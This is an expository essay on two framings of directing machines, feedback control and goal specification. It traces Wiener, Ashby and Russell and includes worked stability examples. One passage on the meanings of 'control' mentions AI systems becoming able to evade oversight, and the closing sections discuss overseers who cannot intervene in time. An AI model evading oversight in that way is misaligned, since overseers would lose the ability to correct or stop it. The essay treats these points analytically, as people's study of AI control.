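# Feedback Control and Goal Specification: Two Framings of the Problem of Directing Autonomous Machines

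## Background: feedback loops and stated objectives

In feedback control, a device measures how far a machine is from a wanted state and acts to close the gap. Goal specification means stating what a machine should achieve so that it pursues what people want. Both address the problem of getting an autonomous machine to do what its users need without a human operator. In the 1940s, people who worked on automatic machines treated this mostly as a problem of feedback. One of them was the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, treat it mostly as a problem of specifying goals, and some of them quote Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose people put into a machine.

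A household thermostat is simple enough to show both views, along with most of the vocabulary.

### The thermostat as a feedback loop

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. That setting is the reference value, or setpoint, which is the state the device has to reach and hold. A sensor inside the thermostat measures the air and reads 17 °C. The controller compares the reading with the setting, and the difference of 3 degrees is the error signal. The controller responds by opening the gas valve. The furnace is the actuator, the part that changes the temperature, and the room is the process, the thing being controlled. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, the error shrinks, and the loop repeats.

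Heat meanwhile leaks out through the walls. Engineers call such influences disturbances, and the lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* list opening doors, the weather outside and the number of people in the house. The controller needs no information about any of them. It receives a reading below 20 whether the cause is a draught or a cold front, and it responds in the same way. Much of the appeal of feedback is that a designer does not have to foresee what will go wrong, provided that the sensor detects the effect and the furnace can produce more heat than the house loses on its worst day.

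The general name for this arrangement is negative feedback. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes a mechanism that detects the result of its own action and calculates a correction from the difference between that result and "a pre-specified goal". The feedback is negative because the correction works to reduce that difference.

A heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, regardless of the room's temperature. Engineers call this open-loop control, and they call what a thermostat does closed-loop control. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, sums up the open-loop method as "make a plan and execute it". The plan works on mornings like the one the owner had in mind, but if someone leaves a window open, the heater still stops at eight, even if the room is cold.

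*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, shows the benefit of feedback by comparing two cruise controls in a simplified model of a car. Both are set to 65 miles an hour. The open-loop version fixes the throttle at the position that gives 65 on a level road, and a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles an hour. The closed-loop version uses the speedometer reading to open the throttle in proportion to the error, and the same slope slows the car by about 0.05 miles an hour. However, the closed-loop car runs roughly 0.6 miles an hour too slow even on a level road, because this kind of controller needs some error to hold the throttle open.

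Plans are still useful because feedback acts only after something has gone wrong. Course slides from Portland State University list this as a drawback of feedback. Power station operators know the daily pattern of electricity demand, so they can signal the boiler controller before the load arrives. Engineers often use a plan and a feedback loop together.

Three properties determine whether a loop behaves well. One is gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to a given error. High gain lets the cruise control above perform well on hills, but designers cannot raise it indefinitely. When a public-address amplifier is turned up too far, for example, sound from the loudspeakers enters the microphone and comes back louder, and the system squeals.

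Delay is the time between a change in the process and the correction for it. In *Places to Intervene in a System* (Nonprofit Quarterly), the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the taps. She got hot water, then cold, then hot again, because each time she was correcting an error that was a minute old. A furnace has a milder form of the same problem. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a panel report on control engineering, points out that a good thermostat therefore shuts the heating off slightly before the room reaches the setpoint.

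A feedback system is stable if disturbances die away or stay bounded instead of growing. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the furnace off a little above that temperature and on again a little below it. The room never settles at exactly 20 degrees, but the system is still stable because the swings stay small. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat could throw the temperature of a house into "violent oscillations", which he compared to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings past the cigarette he is reaching for and then back past it again.

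A feedback loop can be stable even when its target is wrong. A thermostat that holds a nursery at 35 °C despite draughts is stable, but the room is too hot for a baby.

### The thermostat as an objective function

It is possible to describe the same device without mentioning a loop. One simply states what it should accomplish: keep the squared distance between the room temperature and 20 °C as small as possible, added up over the day. With hourly readings T₁, T₂ and so on, the quantity is

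J = (T₁ − 20)² + (T₂ − 20)² + …

A rule of this kind, which gives every outcome a number that a system should minimise (or, in other cases, maximise), is an objective function. A system that chooses its actions by how well they score on this function is an optimiser.

The formula leaves out the valve, the sensor and the furnace, so a heat pump or a person tending a wood stove could also score well on it. It does contain judgements about outcomes, some of which are easy to miss. A house that stays at 18 °C for ten hours scores 4 an hour, or 40 in all. A house that spends nine hours at exactly 20 °C and one hour at 14 °C scores 36, which is better under this rule. If a fourth power replaces the square, the totals become 160 and 1,296, and the first house does much better. The physics of heating doesn't determine which power to use, but the choice might matter a good deal to a family with a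 newborn. The formula also leaves out the gas bill and whether anyone is at home.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this way of building machines the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He notes that control theorists work the same way when they minimise cost functions. The history in *Overview of the Field* supports this. According to that chapter, the optimal control theory of the 1960s supplied exact conditions under which a controller minimises a cost function that somebody has already specified.

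The thermostat raises one question about how the machine reaches its target and another about who chose the target and whether it is the right one.

Engineering descriptions of control systems tend to leave out the person who chooses the goal. The American Automatic Control Council's *What is Automatic Control?* includes the set point in its list of elements but notes that it is "not a physical thing". Lecture notes from the University of Technology, Iraq (2024) treat an electric switch as a control system and define the person who flips it as outside that system. This omission does little harm for a thermostat, because the person who chose 20 degrees lives in the house, feels the cold and can turn the dial. That person's adjustments amount to a second, slower feedback loop.

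Even in a house, though, the machine's target can differ from what people want, because the loop acts on a temperature reading. In the textbook chapter, a thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C) hangs in a living room near a roaring fire. It registers a warm house while someone in the study shivers. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the wall behind his thermostat, and he now freezes in his study whenever dinner is baking on a cold day.

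The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory, whose job was to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The textbook concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, and an automatic controller would certainly not have used the tap. But the instruction was also at fault, because it specified the thermometer reading instead of the temperature of the batch, and a better feedback loop would not have fixed that.

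Newer thermostats set their own targets. Some have a motion detector and learn from the household's habits what the temperature should be at each hour, which the textbook counts as an example of artificial intelligence. But somebody still decided that movement is good evidence of what people want, and it can mislead when someone is ill in bed and moves little. *Subjective functions* (2025) asks more generally where objective functions come from. In standard reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the goals are given to the system. The paper instead proposes objectives defined by the system's own internal state. This would change the source of the target, but it leaves open whether people would be content with the result.

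### Two framings

The control-theoretic framing is the view that directing a machine mainly means measuring its errors and correcting them in time, without causing instability. The goal-specification framing is the view that directing a machine mainly means making sure it tries to achieve what people want.

Russell (2019) expresses the second view in a set of slides by changing a pronoun. The usual definition counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to further *its* objectives, whereas Russell calls it beneficial only to the extent that its actions are likely to further *ours*. In an essay for OpenMind, he complains that the disciplines built around optimising objectives, including control theory, offer little guidance on how to identify the right purpose.

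Both definitions include the word "chiefly" because they describe emphases, and many authors combine them. Asaro's account of negative feedback already includes a goal, and Pangaro's *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics* introduces the subject as having a goal and taking action to achieve it. Russell, in turn, wants machines that people can correct. Another of his slide decks describes a robot that is unsure of its objective. The robot reasons that a human would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong, so it lets the human do so.

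Recent work openly combines the two framings. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, hold that anyone in control needs the ability to set goals and a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. They add that the loop must have enough different responses to cope with disturbances, and that the goals of its parts must agree with the goals of the whole. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one section on defining a system's purpose and another on assessing the risk of losing control.

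In practice, the framings differ in where a person looks first when something goes wrong. If the study is cold, an engineer who thinks in terms of control theory checks the sensor, the delay and the size of the furnace, while someone who thinks in terms of goals asks what the 20 degrees was meant to achieve and whose comfort it represented. In this case both would probably end up moving the thermostat.

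### Three meanings of "control"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "control". *Overview of the Field* opens by acknowledging that the word has many meanings, which vary between communities, and at least three of them appear in writing about autonomous machines.

In engineering, to control something is to regulate a variable. The thermostat controls the temperature, and the cruise control controls the speed.

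In ordinary and military speech, to control is to give orders. Chin and colleagues quote a definition of control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Wiener deliberately brought this sense close to the engineers' one. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that his situation when he gives an order to a machine is much the same as when he gives one to a person, since in both cases an order goes out and a signal of compliance comes back. His example in *Cybernetics* was a railway signalman, who must not assume that the switches have moved as ordered, since they may have frozen in place. Each switch therefore signals its actual position back to the tower. On this view, a setpoint is a kind of order and a sensor reading is a kind of acknowledgement. The comparison is illuminating, but it also makes it easy to move from one sense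 of "control" to the other without noticing.

In discussions of AI risk, control usually means that people can stop or change the machine. An overseer is a person, organisation or program that watches a machine and can correct or stop it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, for instance because they have become able to evade oversight. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) says the phrase can mean that something fails to run by the rules or by people's wishes, or that people lose their ability to operate and manage it. However, the "problem of control" in the title of Russell's chapter is largely a problem about objectives.

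Regulating temperature, taking orders and being stoppable are separate properties, and a thermostat can have any of them without the others. If its dial is stuck at 30 °C in a house where nobody can reach the gas tap or the fuse box, it still regulates the temperature well, but nobody can change its setting or stop it. Anyone can unplug a bare electric heater, but it does not regulate the temperature. So when an engineer claims that feedback keeps a system under control, the claim may be true in the sense that the temperature is regulated, even if the householder has no control over the system.

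Chin and colleagues define control even more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. One of their examples is a court system overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. The judges would be unable to do their job even if every program involved had a working off switch.

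## The 1940s case: control as feedback, stability and error correction

Engineers used feedback long before anyone developed a general theory of it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, cites nineteenth-century steam-engine governors and household thermostats. On his account, the founders of cybernetics generalised this familiar idea as far as they could. They held that machines, animals and people all pursue purposes through negative feedback. If they were right, getting a machine to carry out a purpose was an engineering problem for which engineers already had much of the mathematics.

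### The anti-aircraft predictor

The theory grew out of an attempt to shoot down aircraft. As Wiener explains in *Cybernetics*, planes had become so fast by the start of the Second World War that the old methods of aiming no longer worked. A plane flying at 150 metres a second covers a kilometre and a half while a shell spends ten seconds in the air, so the gun has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device to calculate that position from the plane's track.

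The simplest way to predict a plane's position is to extend its track in a straight line. This often works, because a plane that keeps turning takes longer to complete its mission and is in danger for longer. Once the first shell bursts, however, the pilot will probably zigzag. If he could change course freely, prediction would be nearly hopeless. But a very sharp turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and the plane takes time to respond to its controls. A pilot under fire also tends to use manoeuvres he has practised. The plane's past track therefore gives some information about its future one. Wiener and Bigelow looked for mathematical operations to extract this information, and tested them on the differential analyser, a calculating machine that Vannevar Bush had developed.

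The problem involved the gun crew as well as the pilot. Radar sometimes pointed the gun directly, but more often a human gun-pointer or gun-trainer did part of the aiming. Wiener wrote that designers had to know these men's characteristics "in order to incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control". The gunner, the gun and the target thus belonged in a single set of equations, which had to describe a man in the same terms as a motor.

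Wiener and Bigelow found that description in feedback. A person reaching for a pencil decides to pick it up but does not decide which muscles to contract, and few people could name them. The nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand still has to go, and this remaining distance is an error signal.

If voluntary movement works by feedback, it ought to fail in the ways that feedback machines fail. Engineers knew one such failure, called hunting, well from the steering engines of ships. When a correction is too abrupt and arrives late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction makes it overshoot further the other way, and the mechanism oscillates wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness made patients oscillate like this when they tried to pick something up. He answered at once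 that purpose tremor did, and that it was often associated with injury to the cerebellum.

Wiener considered this "a most significant confirmation". It was only one case, and two kinds of shaking can resemble each other without having the same cause. But the theory had implied that such an illness could exist before Wiener knew of one. The predictor provides no comparable support, since Pickering reports that the project "was not a success".

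### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out the theory in seven pages. They examine only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore what the object is made of. They define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and classify it through a series of divisions, the first based on where the energy comes from. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own response. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the thrower. A soaring bird is also passive, because it uses energy that stays in the air around it.

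"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Many useful machines are not purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final position. A gun can be fired at random.

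A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers by the angle between its heading and the direction of its target. This angle acts as an error signal, and the rudder turns to reduce it. If the target changes course, the angle changes and so does the steering. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and say engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

The words "may be interpreted" are hard to reconcile with "intrinsically", because they make purpose depend partly on an observer, while "intrinsically" places it in the machine. The three men conceded that their definition was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they thought the concept too useful to give up. Their defence starts from human action. When someone decides to drink from a glass, they argued, the person selects a purpose and the movements follow automatically. They regarded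 this as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation, but for the torpedo they could point only to its steering.

They next divide purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback behaviour. A snake sees a frog before it strikes, but the strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably cannot travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter it. The strike is therefore non-feedback behaviour, like the heater on a timer. They also claim, more broadly, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. The two claims are compatible only if the snake's first sight of the frog counts as such a signal.

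Feedback behaviour may be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, without predicting. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, so it must predict one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two, the target's and the stone's. The senses limit prediction. According to the paper, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can judge only distance by smell. The paper speculates that people might differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

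Rosenblueth and colleagues used this classification to redefine teleological behaviour as behaviour that negative feedback controls. Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect. If a torpedo hits a ship at five past ten, the collision cannot have steered it at three minutes past. Negative feedback needs no such cause, because the torpedo steers by its angle to the ship at three minutes past. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. This is a gain even for someone who doubts the rest of the theory, because it explains how a mechanism can keep heading for an end without any influence from the future.

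The same paper describes how such a mechanism fails. Suppose a machine is built to run into a moving light and steers by the light's direction and intensity. The light moves to the left, and the machine turns after it but swings too far. The light is now well to its right, so a stronger signal turns the machine back, and it overshoots by more. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. The paper attributes this to feedback that lacks damping and has become positive at certain frequencies. This means each correction arrives so late that it pushes the machine further in the wrong direction.

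The paper compares this with purpose tremor, in which a patient who shows no obvious disturbance at rest makes larger and larger swings as he brings a glass of water to his mouth, and spills the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote more cautiously that the cerebellum probably has some function in proportioning the muscles' response to incoming sensations.

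### What feedback achieves in *Cybernetics*

Wiener contrasted this patient with another who has the opposite problem. Syphilis has damaged the part of his spinal cord that carries sensations from his legs. His legs are strong, but his brain receives almost no signals from them, so he watches his feet as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. Organised movement evidently needs feedback in the right proportion.

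The book also shows why an engineer would want it. Suppose that a motor multiplies its input by a factor A, and that a feedback connection subtracts λ times the output from the input. Then

output = input × A / (1 + λA)

If a heavier load changes A by a small percentage, the output changes by that percentage divided by 1 + λA. With λA equal to 99, a motor that becomes 1% weaker loses only about 0.01% of its output. Feedback therefore makes up for changes in the machine as well as outside disturbances like the cruise control's hill. This is probably the best practical argument for the control-theoretic framing.

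Wiener acknowledged that heavy feedback steadies a system against slow changes but generally makes it less stable at some higher frequencies. Some systems cannot be stabilised by a single loop. His example, from an engineering textbook by L. A. MacColl, is a ship that steers by gyrocompass. If the error in the ship's course determines how fast the rudder turns, no amount of feedback will make the steering stable. If the error determines the rudder's angle, the steering can be stable however strong the feedback. Engineers convert the first arrangement into the second by adding a second loop that compares the course error with the rudder's actual position.

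A feedback system does not always have to wait for a large error. A duck hunter corrects the gap between the gun and the duck's expected position, which Wiener called anticipatory feedback. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a skid but enough to feel how slippery the surface is, and adjusts his steering accordingly. Wiener called this method control by informative feedback and thought that engineers could build it into machines. It works when the small test movements are a good guide to how the car will respond to large ones.

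### Why delay makes correction unstable

Let x(t) be the deviation from the reference value at minute t, for instance the number of degrees by which the water in a tank is too warm. Every minute a controller removes a fraction k of the deviation on its gauge, but the reading is d minutes old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the delay. With no delay, the rule reduces to x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t). A gain of 0.9 reduces a deviation of 10 degrees to 1 degree after one step and 0.1 after two. A gain between 1 and 2 overshoots by less each time, while a gain above 2 makes the swings grow.

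Now suppose that the reading is two minutes old, the gain is still 0.9, and the water has been 10 degrees too warm for three readings in a row. The controller removes 9 degrees and leaves the water only 1 degree too warm. But the next reading is also an old 10, so the controller removes another 9 degrees, and a minute later it does so again. The series runs

1, −8, −17, −17.9, −10.7, 4.6, 20.7

By the fourth value, the water is nearly 18 degrees too cold and the controller has only just stopped cooling it. The heating that follows lasts too long for the same reason. After seven minutes the error is twice what it was at the start, although every correction was the right size for the temperature on the gauge.

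How much gain can such a loop tolerate? The standard method is to try solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, where z may be a complex number. Substituting this into the rule gives

zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + k = 0

A solution dies away if the size of z is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. For very small positive k, every solution dies away. The loop reaches its limit at the smallest k for which some z has a size of exactly 1, so that z can be written as e^(iθ). Rearranged, the equation then reads k = zᵈ(1 − z). The right-hand side has size 2 sin(θ/2) and points at an angle of (d + ½)θ − π/2. Since k is a positive real number, that angle must be zero or a whole number of turns, and the smallest positive θ that satisfies this is π/(2d + 1). The limit is therefore 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is the same number as

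2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

The loop is stable when k lies between 0 and this value. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one minute and 0.618 with a delay of two, so a gain of 0.9 was too high for the tank. With a delay of ten minutes, the limit is about 0.15.

Lower gain restores stability but slows the correction. With k = 0.3 and the same two-minute delay, the tank's temperature error goes through 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3, −2.6, −2.3, −1.6, −0.8 and −0.1. The overshoot is mild and the swings die out, but the water takes ten minutes to get close to the right temperature. An undelayed controller with a gain of 0.9 gets closer in two minutes.

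Wiener worked out a related case, a device that repeats its input T units of time later. Feedback around it is stable up to an intensity of 1. The length of T does not affect this limit because each correction replaces the one before it. In the tank, corrections add up, so a longer delay lets more of them accumulate before the first one shows on the gauge. Wiener also considered devices that respond gradually. In his equations, any amount of feedback is stable if the response lags in one stage, or in two similar stages in a row, but adding a third stage makes feedback unstable above a certain intensity.

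These results support Wiener's claim that engineers understand hunting "very thoroughly from a quantitative point of view". A designer who knows the delay can calculate the largest safe gain before building anything. But the calculation assumes that someone has connected the controller the right way round. If k is negative, each correction adds to the error, and reducing the gain will not help unless it reaches zero.

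### The homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from being connected the wrong way round. He took his problem from living things, whose bodies hold many quantities within narrow limits, a process physiologists call homeostasis. Wiener noted that a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called such quantities essential variables and asked how an animal could learn behaviour that protects them. For example, a kitten may walk almost into the first fire it meets, or spit at it, but later it sits at a comfortable distance, although its genes did not specify that behaviour in detail.

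Ashby's machine, the homeostat, which Asaro dates to 1947, consists of four connected units. Each unit has a pivoted magnet and sends the other units a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. These currents move the other units' magnets, after passing through components that set each current's direction and strength. Depending on the settings, the four magnets either return to the centre after a push or move further away from it.

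If a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to a new group of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Each unit's switch has 25 positions, so the four together provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches keep stepping until the machine reaches a combination that brings all the magnets back within their limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes it in a lecture as double feedback. One loop runs through the organism's ordinary interaction with its environment, and the other runs from the essential variables to the settings that govern that interaction.

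In a test with a single unit of the homeostat, Ashby reversed a connection so that the current drove the magnet away from the centre. The magnet crossed its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

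Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot with reversed connections to the ailerons. When the plane rolls a little, an ordinary autopilot wired this way keeps increasing the roll and never corrects the mistake. A homeostat would make the same mistake until the deviation triggered a change of settings, and would then try other settings until the plane levelled out. Ashby admitted that his machine was not well suited to flying. An ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, whereas he estimated that an ultrastable one needs about six specifications.

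The homeostat extends the feedback view a long way because its designer does not need to know in advance which way to correct. The machine finds that out by itself, but only by failing first. Ashby required the limits that trigger a change to lie inside the limits of survival, since otherwise the animal would die before it could adapt. Even then, a plane close to the ground may not have time for three wrong settings. Ashby also assumed that at least one of the available combinations would work. He later formulated the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs.

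### Whether error correction amounts to purpose

Philosophers objected early on that none of this was purpose in the ordinary sense. Richard Taylor of Brown University criticized the 1943 paper in detail in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, which also printed a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor.

Some of the criticism concerned definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. A marble rolling up the side of a bowl comes close to satisfying this definition, because the slope works against it more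 the higher it climbs. The 1943 classification can exclude the marble, but only because the marble supplies no energy of its own.

The more serious difficulty he raised was how to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly assuming human purposes. Suppose a target-seeking torpedo misses, runs out of fuel and settles on the seabed. It has then reached a final condition with a definite relation to another object, the seabed. Everyone would still say its goal was the ship, and the obvious reason is that people built it to hit ships. A defender of the theory can answer that the torpedo steered in response to the ship's position and never the seabed's. This is a good answer for a torpedo with one sensor and one rudder, because an observer can move the target and see what changes, but it is harder to apply to a machine that responds to many things at once.

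In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from the reply in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls drove it. It would make very little difference to the man, who has to predict where the car will go next, because the car will turn when he turns in either case.

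The example supports the claim that one method can describe both cars, which is most of what the 1943 paper's argument required. It is weaker evidence that the automatic car has a purpose of its own, because if the man were killed, the police would question the driver of the first car and try to find out who built and released the second.

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have offered his own account of purpose, and gave one based on desire and belief. On this kind of view, a person acts purposefully when she wants something and believes her action will help bring it about. This easily accounts for someone who searches the house for keys she left at the office. No signal reaches her from the keys, so her error cannot be her measured distance from them. A feedback theorist could reply that she compares what she sees with an internal standard of having found the keys. But that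 puts the goal inside her, and the 1943 method deliberately ignored what is inside the object.

Hans Jonas (1953), a German-born philosopher, made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics*. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A servomechanism serves the purpose of the people who made it or use it, and correcting its own errors does not give it an end of its own. An animal has ends, in his view, because it needs food and air to survive and so has something at stake in whether its actions succeed.

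Ashby's essential variables partly answer Jonas's objection, since an animal dies when they leave their limits. The homeostat does not, because nothing bad would happen to it if the relay were disconnected and a magnet stayed at 60 degrees. Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one therefore seems right about the devices of the 1940s. It does not count against directing them by feedback, because an engineer usually only needs a machine to serve a purpose, but it does mean that the purpose has to come from outside the machine.

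### The source of the reference value

The theory has little to contribute on that point, and the equation for the tank makes the reason plain. Let T be the water temperature and r the reference value. The full rule is

T(t+1) = T(t) − k [T(t−d) − r]

Subtracting r from both sides and writing x for T − r gives back the equation above, which does not contain r. The largest safe gain is therefore the same for any chosen temperature the heater can reach, and the stability condition gives no reason to prefer one of those temperatures over another.

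The homeostat changes its own connections but does not set its own goal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that the machine's essential values may be interpreted as a goal. The stepping switches can change how the magnets influence one another, but not the angle at which the relay closes, which Ashby chose. In an animal, natural selection presumably set the equivalent limits.

*Cybernetics* introduces the thermostat by noting that there is "a setting for the desired room temperature", then analyzes how the furnace responds. The 1943 paper likewise takes the torpedo's target as given. If an engineer shows that the steering is stable, the result applies to any ship the mechanism can lock onto, including the one that launched the torpedo.

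## How Wiener came to warn about the purpose put into the machine

Wiener began writing about badly chosen orders to machines soon after he finished *Cybernetics*. In 1949 The New York Times asked him to describe "the ultimate machine age". Lester Markel, its Sunday editor, disliked the first draft and wanted another. An editor then proposed combining the two, but Wiener was in Mexico, could not easily get hold of the first draft, and gave up. The second draft stayed in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012. The journalist John Markoff later published long excerpts from it.

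In that essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), Wiener described a factory with almost no employees. Computers read gauges and thermometers, then turn shafts or let chemicals into a tank. Other gauges compare what the equipment does with what it should do and send both readings back to the computer. This is the error-correcting loop of the 1943 paper on a larger scale. But Wiener added that machines will do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". His example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The gauges would not catch a mistake like the father's, because they check the factory's performance against its instructions, and the mistake is in the instructions.

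In the same essay, Wiener also warned that every degree of independence people give a machine that learns from experience is a degree of possible defiance, and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. The problem with the monkey's paw is nearly the opposite, because the paw is too obedient. Wiener used tales of magic to illustrate both dangers and did not clearly separate them.

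*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) repeats the advice about genies and three wishes. Wiener extended it to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He warned that people who hand a decision to any of these will not get the right answer unless they ask the right question. But he did not yet present actual machines as much of a threat. In a passage that *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes, he called them "helpless by themselves" and worried that some people would use them to control the rest.

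Wiener took a similar view in a 1952 paper on the future of automatic machinery. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who worked at IBM, discusses that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He quotes Wiener as saying that the danger was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not a machine with a will of its own. By the end of the 1950s Wiener was much more worried, and one of his main examples was a checkers program that Samuel had written.

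### A program that beat its programmer

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained how a game-playing program chooses its moves. It gives each legal move a figure of merit, which is a weighted sum of factors such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. It then plays the move with the highest total.

Suppose the weights for command, mobility and pieces are 9, 4 and 4, as in one of Wiener's illustrations. A move that scores 5, 2 and 1 gets 45 + 8 + 4 = 57. Another move that scores 4, 4 and 2 gets 36 + 16 + 8 = 60, so the program plays it. If the weights change to 10, 3 and 2, the totals become 58 and 56, and the program plays the first move instead. A program with fixed weights has what Wiener called a rigid personality, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program stops from time to time to search the record of past games for weights that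 favour the positions found in games it won.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of their maker. *God and Golem, Inc.* adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat his program again after a little more instruction. His loss of control was also limited. He could not predict the program's moves well enough to win, but he could still switch it off, and its weights changed without changing what counted as winning.

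### The argument of 1960

Wiener's paper appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960 and grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but argued that they may do so only after it has finished its task, when criticism is too late to help. He compared this to a driver who sees the danger and reacts, but hits a wall before he can stop the car.

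Wiener's argument centers on his remark that "human action is a feedback action". A person who supervises a machine watches what it does, compares this with what should happen, and intervenes if the two differ. The supervisor is therefore a controller in a feedback loop, and the loop can fail in the ways engineers and physiologists already knew about.

One of these is a lack of information. Wiener returned to the patient from *Cybernetics* whose strong legs send almost no signals to his brain. He called this condition, ataxia, as much of a deprivation as paralysis. Similarly, an overseer who has a working off switch but does not find out in time that he should press it is as unable to stop the machine in time as one who has no switch. Showing that the switch works therefore does not fully establish that people can stop the machine.

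The overseer can also be too slow. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener then turned to the order itself. He expected poor results when two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" work together without a complete understanding of their common purpose. His best-known sentence concerns machines that people "cannot efficiently interfere" with once they have started them, because the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. People who use such a machine, he wrote, "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

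Wiener warned that people must get the purpose right in advance if they cannot correct the machine later. When they can correct it, they can start with less certainty about the purpose, although Wiener still expected any misunderstanding about it to produce unsatisfactory results. For example, a householder who can turn the thermostat's dial again need not work out the ideal temperature beforehand.

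The condition combines speed, irrevocability and missing data, which do not always occur together. A word processor can replace a name throughout a long document faster than anyone can follow, but the writer can undo the change. A crew may take two days to demolish the wrong house, which gives the owner time to stop them, but an owner who is abroad may not hear about it until afterwards. Speed is dangerous mainly when it leaves no time to learn what is happening or when nobody can reverse the result.

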